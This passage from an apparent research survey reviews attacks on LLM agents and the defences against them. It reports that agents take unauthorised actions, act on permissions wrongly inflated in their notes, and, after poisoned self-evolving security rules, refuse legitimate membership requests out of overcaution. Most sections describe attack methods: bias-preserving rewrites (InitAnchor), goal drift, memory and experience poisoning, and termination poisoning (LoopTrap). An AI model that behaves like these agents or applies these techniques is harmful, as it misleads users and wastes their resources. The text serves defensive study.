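Zang and colleagues used their three factors to build InitAnchor, software that rewrites the attacker's material so that the bias in it is more likely to survive the first correction. In one setting, the software could query the target agent up to 50 times beforehand and receive summaries of its plans. In the other, it had no access to the target and tried out its rewrites on a different model.

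The researchers tested InitAnchor on five models and six agent designs: the four above, plus versions of Self-Refine and Reflexion with prompts that warned about misleading material. The attack succeeded 76.1% of the time with access to the target and 72.0% without it. With no attack, agents reached the attacker's preferred verdict in 9.0% of cases. The first round corrected only 21% and 25% of the adversarial directions. The warnings changed success rates by about 5 points at most, and did not always lower them.

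Agents also took more rounds on average under attack (5.1 and 4.8) than without an attack (3.9). Despite the extra chances to correct themselves, they still usually ended with the wrong verdict, so simply allowing more rounds is unlikely to help.

None of the six existing defences tested reduced the attack success rate below 49%. Filters that look for suspicious text helped least because the rewritten material contained no overt instructions to detect. Using GPT-5 to rewrite the material in neutral language, or altering the input text by another method, reduced the rate to between 51% and 63%. The best defence was CaMeL, which plans before the agent reads untrusted text, but attacks still succeeded in 53% of cases when the attacker had access to the target and 49% when the attacker did not.

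CaMeL has limited success because of what the attacker wants. In most of the attacks described so far, the agent does something the user never authorised, such as emailing files to a stranger. In this attack, the user asks for a verdict and the agent gives a biased one. Every step the agent takes may be one the user would expect, so limits on its actions would not prevent the attack. A verdict on a loan application must also depend on the application, which the attacker wrote. The harm comes when a person or another program acts on the verdict.

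Success rates for biased judgements therefore cannot be compared with those for stolen data or unauthorised payments. There is also no human baseline, and some of the rewritten material might mislead a loan officer too, especially one who did not check the policy.

The researchers repeated the test, without access to the target, on six widely used systems: the commercial platforms Qianfan, Coze and GPTs, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and the open-source toolkits LangChain and AutoGen. The attack's success rate ranged from 59% to 78% and averaged 69.3%. The test shows that the attack transfers between kinds of software, but the researchers built all the agents and supplied the tools themselves, so they did not test any agent that a bank or employer was already using.

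### Keeping the evidence and dropping the conclusions

Their proposed defence edits the agent's memory within a task. Before each planning round, a second model rewrites the history. It keeps completed steps, tool calls and the evidence they returned, and removes recommendations, explanations and future plans. The agent can then revise its plan without its earlier verdict in the history.

On Reflexion, this cut InitAnchor's success from 82% to 35% with access to the target, and from 73% to 28% without it. The results on ReAct were similar. The share of directions corrected in the first round rose from 16% to 46% and from 24% to 58%. These large improvements from a small change support the idea that the agent's own stated conclusions help keep the bias in place.

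The researchers report only attack success and first-round correction, so the defence's effect on ordinary work is unknown. An agent might repeat a failed approach if the record no longer includes the reason it abandoned that approach. The defence also deliberately keeps what tools return, so a forged error message would stay in the record as evidence. The model that rewrites the history reads the attacker's text too, and could be misled in the same way as an evaluator. A clean restart would remove more of the history, but the agent would have to read the attacker's document again.

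### Foot-in-the-door attacks

Earlier work had suggested that the agent's first reaction to an injection is especially important. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) placed a harmless request, such as a simple calculation, alongside a malicious one. They named the attack after the sales technique of asking for a small favour before a large one. Unlike InitAnchor, their attack aims to make the agent take unauthorised actions, such as transferring money or sending out passwords.

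The tests covered four models of the time, using 510 attacks that each called for one harmful action. Ordinary injections succeeded in 41.9% of valid runs on average. Adding a harmless request raised this to 76.4%, with the largest increase on GPT-4o-mini, from 9.3% to 54.1%. When the harmless request called for a tool that the agent did not have, average success was only 47.0%. This suggests that carrying out the harmless request matters, not just reading it.

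Nakash and colleagues then wrote the intention to carry out the attack into the agent's first thought. With that thought in place, ordinary injections succeeded 87.8% of the time on average, and on GPT-4o-mini the success rate rose from 9.3% to 95.4%. The agents seldom reconsidered an intention once it was in their own record. This resembles the effect of a biased first plan, but the researchers inserted the thought themselves, so the result does not show how often an attacker could plant one.

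Three defenses were meant to make the agent reflect before acting. One added a request for self-reflection to the agent's prompt. The other two used a separate model to check the agent's thought, one for signs of hesitation and the other for an unsafe action. The table gives attack success when the harmless request was a calculation, and false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts.

| Defence | Mixtral | Llama-3.1 | Llama-3 | GPT-4o-mini | False alarms |
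|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 65.5% | – |
| Self-reflection prompt | 74.5% | 93.9% | 89.2% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Check for hesitation | 67.4% | 85.6% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Check for safety | 8.6% | 12.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 16% |

Self-reflection hardly helped. Checking for hesitation missed most attacks, which suggests the agents usually complied without expressing doubt. The safety check was far better, but its false alarms would add up over a long task. If each check has an independent 16% chance of a false alarm, 58% of harmless tasks with five checks would have at least one.

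These success rates are mainly of historical interest because the models are old. But Zang and colleagues used the same attack on GPT-5.1 in their round-by-round tests, along with two others.

### Goals that drift over long tasks

A biased first plan gives the attacker an advantage. They can also try to change an agent's goal gradually, through many pieces of text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" by having agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents had one goal, such as maximising profits, while emails and news articles pushed them towards another, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some extent, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

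*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) treats drift as a deliberate attack, one of five types in its benchmark of 644 test cases. In its main example, a shopping agent must buy the cheapest suitable product, and the attacker adds text to search results and product pages. One user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt for less than $70. The agent paid $13.71 without the attack and $49.99 with it. Both shirts met the user's stated requirements, so a check on price limits would not have caught the problem.

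The researchers also tested two defences, repeating the user's request in every round and using a small classifier to detect malicious instructions in tool results.

| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Instruction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
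| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to subtle influences that build up gradually. But their methods also include fake updates to the user's preferences and direct orders to ignore the price rule. The detector's strong results on four of the models suggest that much of the added text looked like ordinary injected instructions, one of which might have been enough for the attack to succeed.

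They compared one-shot and gradual versions of a different type of attack, in which the agent carries out an extra task for the attacker. Spreading the attack over several steps raised its success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o, but the rate stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is no equivalent comparison for drift.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with newer models and found almost no drift under the same kind of pressure. Drift returned when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In a longer test where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered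 fully in every version of the share-trading test. Most models recovered well in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, so inherited drift depends heavily on the task.

GPT-5.1 did worse in the other two studies, where drift attacks succeeded against it 73.7% of the time and InitAnchor in more than 70% of cases. The attacks require different kinds of resistance. In the share-trading test, the goal was explicit and the messages only argued against it. In AgentLAB, some of the text claimed that the user had changed their mind, which, if true, would have been a good reason to change course. InitAnchor left the user's goal alone and distorted the evidence, so an agent could pursue that goal throughout and still recommend the wrong loan.

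## Lessons from failure stored as memory

A biased plan normally disappears with the record of its task. But many agents keep notes after a task ends to avoid repeating mistakes, and a wrong note can mislead them in later tasks that have little to do with the original one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of how this should work. An agent fails a coding problem three times, rereads its records of the attempts, and concludes that it keeps forgetting to handle an empty input list. It stores that conclusion, then retrieves it on the next attempt and checks for empty lists. The stored lesson leaves out the details of the attempts, which makes it easy to reuse but hard to check.

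A false lesson can also prevent its own correction. If the agent in the price-file example wrongly notes that the converter doesn't work on this supplier's files, it will stop using the converter and never find out that the note is wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls such self-reinforcing error the central risk of this kind of memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent that judges its own attempts stores lessons that agree with each other but are wrong.

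### Wrong diagnoses without an attacker

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines existing logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes advice to itself after each failure, for false lessons. The main logs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, which had made up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The model needed at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of those, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

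None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the agent had to handle, even though every attempt began with the correct task description. In the worst case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

Dixit and colleagues blame pass-or-fail feedback, from which the agent learns that an attempt failed but not which step went wrong, so it makes up a plausible reason. In logs from a simulated online shop, 56% of the repetitive reflections described a mistake, such as choosing the wrong item, without identifying the requirement it violated. Reflections became repetitive on 32% of the ALFWorld tasks that needed them and 82% of the shopping tasks, but on only 17% of coding tasks, where tests showed the agent which check had failed. This fits the explanation, although the three kinds of task differ in many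 other ways.

The evidence that these reflections did harm is weaker. When the researchers erased the agent's memory before each attempt, it solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its reflections, it had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 even without memory, and the researchers conclude that those were too hard. But their results also list how many attempts the original agent took to solve each task, and the number is below ten for ten of these 14. If those figures are right, either the agent did better on these ten tasks with its false reflections than without them, or the rerun differed in some other way.

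The researchers then replaced the agent's own diagnosis with a software-compiled list of its failed or repeated actions. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, partly because the new prompt restated the task and asked for exact object names. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. When required to quote the failed step, it solved only two. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, and also solved two. The tomato error may therefore be limited to an old model, but a diagnosis can name the right object and still be wrong.

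Reflexion's notes normally stay with the task that produced them. ExpeL, a later design, combines lessons from many tasks into a shared list of rules that the agent reads in every task. Dixit and colleagues argue that a false rule could become entrenched after just two votes of agreement from the model and would then affect every task, but they did not test this. Such votes would be weak evidence for a rule if they came from the same model and relied on the same uninformative feedback.

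### How a note gains authority

When an agent rewrites what it has read as a note, it often leaves out who said it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with pairs of histories containing the same statement. The user made the statement in one history, and in the other it came from another source, such as a tool result or the agent's own suggestion. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a statement from another source more authority than that source had.

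On average, this happened to 17.8% of the outside statements. The models kept another 8.2% with the source's status intact and did not store the rest. About two-thirds of the stored statements had gained authority they should not have had.

The researchers then gave models a task that depended on notes with no source. Without the source, the models could not tell whether the user had authorised the action. They took it in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had.

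Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found a similar problem without an attacker in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. One model kept notes on changing permissions in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and another acted on them. In one case, a buyer could still order lunches but could no longer order coffee. An accounting record later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model added the refreshments to the permission in its notes, and the second could then order them.

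Once a false permission was in the notes, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the notes, the unauthorised action occurred in 1 of 390 trials. The acting models had no other record of the permissions. They had not written the notes, so a bias toward their own output can't explain why they relied on them.

The researchers also added the agent's decisions to the history that the note-writing model read. That model created 171 permission records based only on these log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. For example, it could turn a record that the agent had ordered something into permission to order it. After three rounds, the agents carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer legitimate requests than in the comparison runs, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

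### Harmful rules from plausible cases

Obsessive Experience Poisoning is an attack that makes an agent write a harmful rule for itself. In *OEP* (2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the agent's memory. The attacker submits problems with solutions, each followed by a story about a disaster. Each solution is meant to be correct for its unusual problem but to use a method that fails on ordinary ones. The agent reflects on these cases, writes a general rule, and applies it to other people's tasks.

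The researchers submitted ten cases in each of three domains. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Domain | Agent stored the intended rule | Attack success | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 77% | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| Medical exam questions | 68% | 52% | 87% | 43% |
| Tool use | 85% | 72% | 98% | 87% |

In the tool-use domain, the attacker wanted to waste the user's money, and the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.9. Success rates do not measure harm, as Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*. An unnecessary tool call and a wrong diagnosis each count as one success here.

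The disaster stories raised the attack success rate the most. Attacks succeeded 5% to 9% of the time with the problems alone, 10% to 18% with solutions added, and 52% to 72% with the stories added as well. The examples in the paper also do not match its description of correct cases. They show an ordinary answer or method and then label it a catastrophic mistake. The agent in these examples believes a false report of failure, much like an agent that believes a forged error message.

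Wang and colleagues suggest that agents question their own rules less than they question outside text, but their evidence only partly supports this. When the agent kept the cases but wrote no rule, attacks still succeeded 47%, 34% and 65% of the time in the three domains. Writing a rule raised these rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, but a general rule might influence the agent more than individual cases do, even if the agent didn't write it.

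The attack requires a memory shared between users, since otherwise the attacker would harm only their own results. It worked best when the agent reflected only on the attacker's cases, and poorly when most of the cases were ordinary. A busy agent with many users would usually have a mixture. But once the rule was in memory, it lasted. In the tool-use domain, attacks still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 harmless requests.

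Some evidence suggests that more capable agents are more exposed. Attacks succeeded about 30% of the time on GPT-4o-mini in every domain, compared with 44% to 73% on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-max. GPT-4o-mini also stored the intended rule less often, so it may have been worse at learning from experience. There was no clear ranking among the four stronger models.

GPT-5.4, running in the open-source agent OpenClaw, fell from 99% to 29% in maths, a larger drop than GPT-4o's, and from 93% to 69% in medicine, a smaller drop. The software was different too, so these results can't isolate the effect of the model, but they show that a stronger model can be badly affected.

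### A defence that learns to refuse

Security software that learns from attacks can also learn the wrong lesson. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews an agent's completed tasks and, if its judge finds that the agent did something harmful, writes a rule for future tasks. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) hid an instruction in a mock Slack workspace telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, did so. SED's judge flagged this as harmful, but the rule SED wrote was too broad, and the agent later refused membership changes that the user had asked for.

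Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, five in each of ten runs. After a single attack, it completed 18 of 50, or 36%. In a second set of ten runs, it completed 52%. The agent refused at least one legitimate request in every attacked run. It still completed all the unrelated tasks, and SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts. The attacker therefore gained no control over the agent but stopped people from using part of it. Later harmless use raised the success rate to 60–65% without removing the rule.

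The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction the first time. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored such instructions in all 16 trials, so SED would have had nothing to learn from. The agents that most need SED's protection are therefore also the ones an attacker can use against it.

SED's judge was not misled by any of ten forged claims in tool results that a harmful action had succeeded, apparently because it relied on what the agent had done. But it sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and these mistakes could produce rules that were too strict even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

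### What survives writing, retrieval and use

A planted instruction can affect a later task only if the memory software stores it and retrieves it at the right time, and the agent then follows it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured each stage. They joined AgentDojo tasks into runs of up to 60 sessions. The agent began each session with only the new request and whatever the memory software retrieved. In the main tests, the attacker added text to one tool result in the first session and did nothing afterwards. The text contained an instruction, not a lesson about failure, but it went through the same steps as a stored lesson.

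The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, in runs limited to one type of work. The first figure in each cell is for the original attack text, and the second is for text that another model tailored to that memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved, per later session | Attacker's aim achieved, per later session | Attacker's aim achieved at least once in the run |
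|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the text in some form. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session. Graphiti kept the text but usually returned short facts instead of the full record, and those facts often left out the attacker's instruction. Even when the agent received the original text, it followed the instruction in at most about a quarter of sessions.

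Each time the agent obeyed the instruction, the software could also store a record of that. In 53% of the Letta sessions that retrieved tailored text, the agent received both the original entry and a later copy or rewrite. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries could make the instruction look like an established practice.

The attack weakened when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the runs mixed four types of work. The attacker then achieved their aim in at most 5% of later sessions, and never on Letta. Even a low rate can matter over a long run, and on Memora 45% of these runs included at least one success. The researchers did not test any defences.

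### Recording the source

One remedy is to store each lesson with a label showing where it came from. When Zhan and colleagues had a model label each note with its source, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 of 350 legitimate tasks, one more than without labels. The agent did poorly on legitimate tasks with or without labels, partly because it had often failed to store the statement it needed.

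A label might only inform the model, or the surrounding software might enforce it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two in a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions, using 150 planted items per model. The assistant could pay suppliers and send them information. With enforcement, it needed the user's approval before acting on a fact from an outside document.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown only | Labels enforced |
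|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The 5% rate on Llama came from tests with a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the rate rose to 15%.

With no attacker, the assistant correctly completed between 89% and 100% of requests without involving the user, depending on the model. Enforcement reduced that share to 86% on every model. Each legitimate outside fact needed one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. Showing labels without enforcing them reduced the share further for the most cautious models, to between 70% and 75%. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes, so the model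 kept asking the same questions. A real user might be slower or less reliable than Motwani's simulated one, who always knew the right answer.

Deleting every note with a doubtful source blocks far more legitimate actions. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping a permission only if everyone cited for it had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2% because the filter removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority.

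Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, reports much smaller drawbacks for four memory defences when there was no attack, with no detectable loss of accuracy and at most 4.5% more text to process. But the source check in that test never blocked anything, so the result is weak evidence about the drawbacks of a stricter check.

A source label also can't show whether a lesson is true. The agent itself wrote the false reflections about a tomato. The attacker in Obsessive Experience Poisoning is a user, and Motwani's software treats what users say as trusted. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that accuracy on a recall test fell from 85% to 30% when plain false statements made up 1.2% of a memory. A filter for suspicious content blocked none of the 360 false entries, and ranking memories by source worked no better than having no defence.

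*Forget to Improve* (2026), which used small models, found that combining source scores with regular forgetting worked better. Attack success fell from about 80% to zero. In a further test, most of the poisoned entries already in memory disappeared within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed. Attackers regained some success by forging an entry's origin so that the agent appeared to have written it. Source labels on tool results have the same weakness.

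### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should improve and how to check. The software then tries the lesson out temporarily on three sets of tasks:

- 8 where it should help;
- 16 designed to show whether it is too broad;
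- 16 that the agent could already do.

By default, it stores the lesson only if the first set improves by at least 3 percentage points, no more than 5% of the second set fail, and the average loss on the third is at most 1 point. A useful lesson that fails in a limited range of situations can be reworded once to make it narrower.

With this method, 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers left out the second set of tasks. A separate breakdown by benchmark gives rates from 1.9% to 13.1%, and only four of the 14 rates are below 3.6%, so the overall figure may be too low.

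The method discards a substantial amount of useful learning. In one run the software kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected 101 others that had passed the first test, each of which improved the agent's results on some tasks. Those 101 lessons had failed an average of 23% of the tests for excessive breadth, so storing them unchanged would have been risky. Testing also requires many runs. The agent can propose three lessons per task, which means up to 120 test cases, each run with and without the lesson. The method also depends on a reliable way to check results. When a language model made the decision instead, the agent's average score on a set of app tasks fell from 78.8% to 74.1%.

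This kind of test suits Obsessive Experience Poisoning well because the attacker's rule is meant to fail on ordinary problems. Wang and colleagues tried a looser version in which the agent looked for more varied cases before writing a rule. Attack success fell to 37% in maths, 27% in medicine and 46% in tool use. The rates were lower still, at 29%, 21% and 31%, when several agents debated the rule first. Wang and colleagues did not report how many useful lessons either method blocked.

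Noor and Jiang tested SED's new rules on eight invented but legitimate requests and had SED narrow any rule that was too broad. They also tried giving SED a legitimate example alongside the attack before it wrote each rule.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With rules tested and narrowed | 88% | 60% |

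Both methods kept blocking the original injection. The agent still refused some of the user's own requests even when the rule properly exempted them, because it applied the rule too cautiously. Checking only the rule's wording would miss these refusals, so testing also has to include running the agent with the rule in place.

### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a bad lesson can do harm, but it also removes good lessons. Motwani's software deleted outside facts after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. The three models that had never lacked a needed fact before this change then lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests. Expiry could be a bigger problem for lessons about rare failures, since an agent may not need one again until long after it has been deleted.

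Deleting a bad lesson requires knowing where it came from. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items the agent had saved stayed in memory, because nothing linked its notes to their source documents. With labels, none remained. Motwani did not count how many good notes this removed. The labels covered whole sessions, so a useful fact from the same session as a malicious document would have been deleted too.

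Rebuilding the memory from the original history can avoid some of this loss. When Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three blocks of history, unauthorised actions fell from an average of 27.7% to 4.3%, and legitimate ones rose from 94.5% to 96.0%. However, the model that wrote the notes had to read up to three times as much text. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading statement, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. That history contained no attacks. If a malicious document stayed in the history, the model could learn from it again at each rebuild.

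## Repeated attempts and loops that do not end

An agent can also read a malicious document more than once within a single task, if it returns to the document after a failure. This helps an attacker who wants a password, because only one attempt has to succeed, however many fail first. Retries use time and money too, so an attacker can do harm, such as running up a bill, just by keeping the agent from finishing.

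### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent has a probability p of obeying a planted instruction each time it reads it. It resists a single exposure with probability 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, it resists all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 3% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The chance passes 50% at the 23rd exposure. An attacker who runs a tool can also increase k by returning false errors, each of which gives the agent a reason to call the tool again.

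Attempts are often not independent, partly because some cases are easier to attack than others. If an attack always works on 3% of tasks and never works on the rest, ten attempts at each task will still break only 3% of them, but the formula would predict 26% from the average success rate of 3%. Using an average rate in the formula overstates the total whenever cases differ in this way.

Attempts within one task also share a context. An agent that reads the same page with the same request may well respond as it did before, and its earlier refusal or error stays in the context, which can make another refusal more likely. But an attack's chance of success can also rise with each retry, for instance if the attacker runs a live service and changes the error message after every failure.

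### What the measurements show

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published an early test of repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used AgentDojo to test attacks with five malicious goals, including running an untrusted program and emailing out the user's largest files, against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack.

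Developers now report similar figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Many of the figures come from the security firm Gray Swan, whose benchmark uses attacks collected in public competitions. The table below combines the CAISI result with figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for newer models from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

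| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
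| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Repeated attempts always helped the attacker, but by less than the formula predicts. For Fable 5.1, rounding alone could explain the difference. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the July benchmark and 4.8% on the September one, which had more scenarios, so the last two rows do not show how the two models compare.

Differences between cases probably explain much of the shortfall. In July's coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, 7% of attempts succeeded. At that rate in every scenario, the attacker should have broken all 40, but it failed on all 200 attempts in 17 of them. In a separate test of Opus 5 operating a computer's graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios.

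An average rate can therefore greatly understate the risk in some scenarios and overstate it in others. The average of 0.54% per attempt implies a risk of about 5% over ten attempts. In the one vulnerable scenario, the rate was about 7.5% per attempt, which implies a risk of about 54% over ten attempts. In the other 13 scenarios, more attempts made no difference.

Repetition also weakens defences that block most but not all attacks. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. A safeguard that scans tool results cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Some requests in that test went to an older model, so the figures describe the whole service and not Opus 5 alone. Anthropic considers the test far more generous to the attacker than real conditions,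 because the attacker trained on the scenarios it was tested on. A real attacker would also risk detection with each attempt.

### New attempts and retries

These figures are for an attacker who keeps trying. CAISI reports that in the public competition behind the benchmark, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or roughly 600 per person. An attacker can also send one email to a thousand people, and each agent that reads it gives the attacker another chance. Limiting how often any one agent retries would not prevent this.

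When an agent retries a poisoned source, the user, the task and often the text stay the same, and the record includes the previous attempt. The CAISI test repeated the same attacks, but it repeated whole tasks and did not measure retries within one task. Wu and colleagues' Reflexion tests measured retries more directly, and second attempts with the same malicious caption raised the attack success rate by 7 percentage points. Later rounds can't be relied on to undo the harm, because correction rates fall after the first round.

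There is much less evidence on retries than on new attempts. The figures in system cards cannot replace the missing evidence, because the success rate for 15 different attacks on 15 fresh runs could be higher or lower than the rate for an agent that reads one page 15 times.

### Making agents repeat themselves

An attacker can also exploit retries without getting the agent to do anything forbidden. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a website unusable by keeping it busy. They ended the user's request with an instruction to keep repeating the last action. In their main test, which covered 144 cases with simulated tools, the share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2.

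The attack was much less effective when the instruction was placed somewhere an outsider could reach. The researchers built one agent that handled email and another that analysed data files. When the instruction was in the user's request, it worked in 90% of cases on the email agent and 85% on the data agent. It worked in only 20% of cases when it was in a received email, and never when it was in a data file. An emailed instruction to carry out an irrelevant action worked more often, in 60% of cases. Instructions placed in either agent's memory had no effect. The high figures therefore apply mainly to an attacker who can already alter the user's request. All the models tested are also very old.

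An order to repeat an action also looks out of place, and software can easily detect the repetition. A subtler attack gives the agent plausible reasons to think it hasn't finished.

### LoopTrap

In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "termination poisoning" for an attack meant to keep an agent working after it could have stopped. The attacker controls only some of the content that the agent reads, such as a web page. The researchers tested a ReAct agent with eight models on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require browsing, reading files and calculating.

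The researchers first tested ten kinds of text. Some contained a false progress score or a list of further stages. Others contained a claim that experts consult more sources, an instruction to the agent to verify its own verification, or praise for its work and encouragement to continue. They divided the number of steps the agent took with the text by the number it took without it, so a result of 2 means that the task took twice as many steps. The average was 2.33, with a range from 1.99 for circular requirements to 2.71 for praise.

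LoopTrap is software that tailors the text to the model and the task. It first gives the agent four trivial questions, each with and without a planted instruction, to find out which kinds of pressure make the agent work longer. It then writes text that mentions details of the real task, and revises that text when an attempt fails. In the tests, it had up to 20 rounds of three attempts for each combination of model and task.

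| Model | Steps, ten fixed texts | Steps, LoopTrap | Tokens, LoopTrap | Tasks where LoopTrap at least doubled the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× | 4.74× | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× | 4.64× | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 3.36× | 4.07× | 4.48× | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 3.87× | 4.26× | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× | 4.10× | 97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× | 3.67× | 87% |
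| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× | 2.87× | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× | 2.74× | 82% |
| Average | 2.33× | 3.57× | 3.93× | 86% |

GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most resistant to LoopTrap, though it still more than doubled their average number of steps. Resistance to the fixed texts did not reliably predict resistance to LoopTrap. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models least affected by the fixed texts, but LoopTrap prolonged its work more than any other model's.

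The 86% in the last column is cumulative, like the figures for repeated injections. A task is included if any of up to 60 attempts at least doubled the number of steps. The figure was already 79% after five rounds. An attacker who could not test text on the target first, or who got only one chance, would probably do worse.

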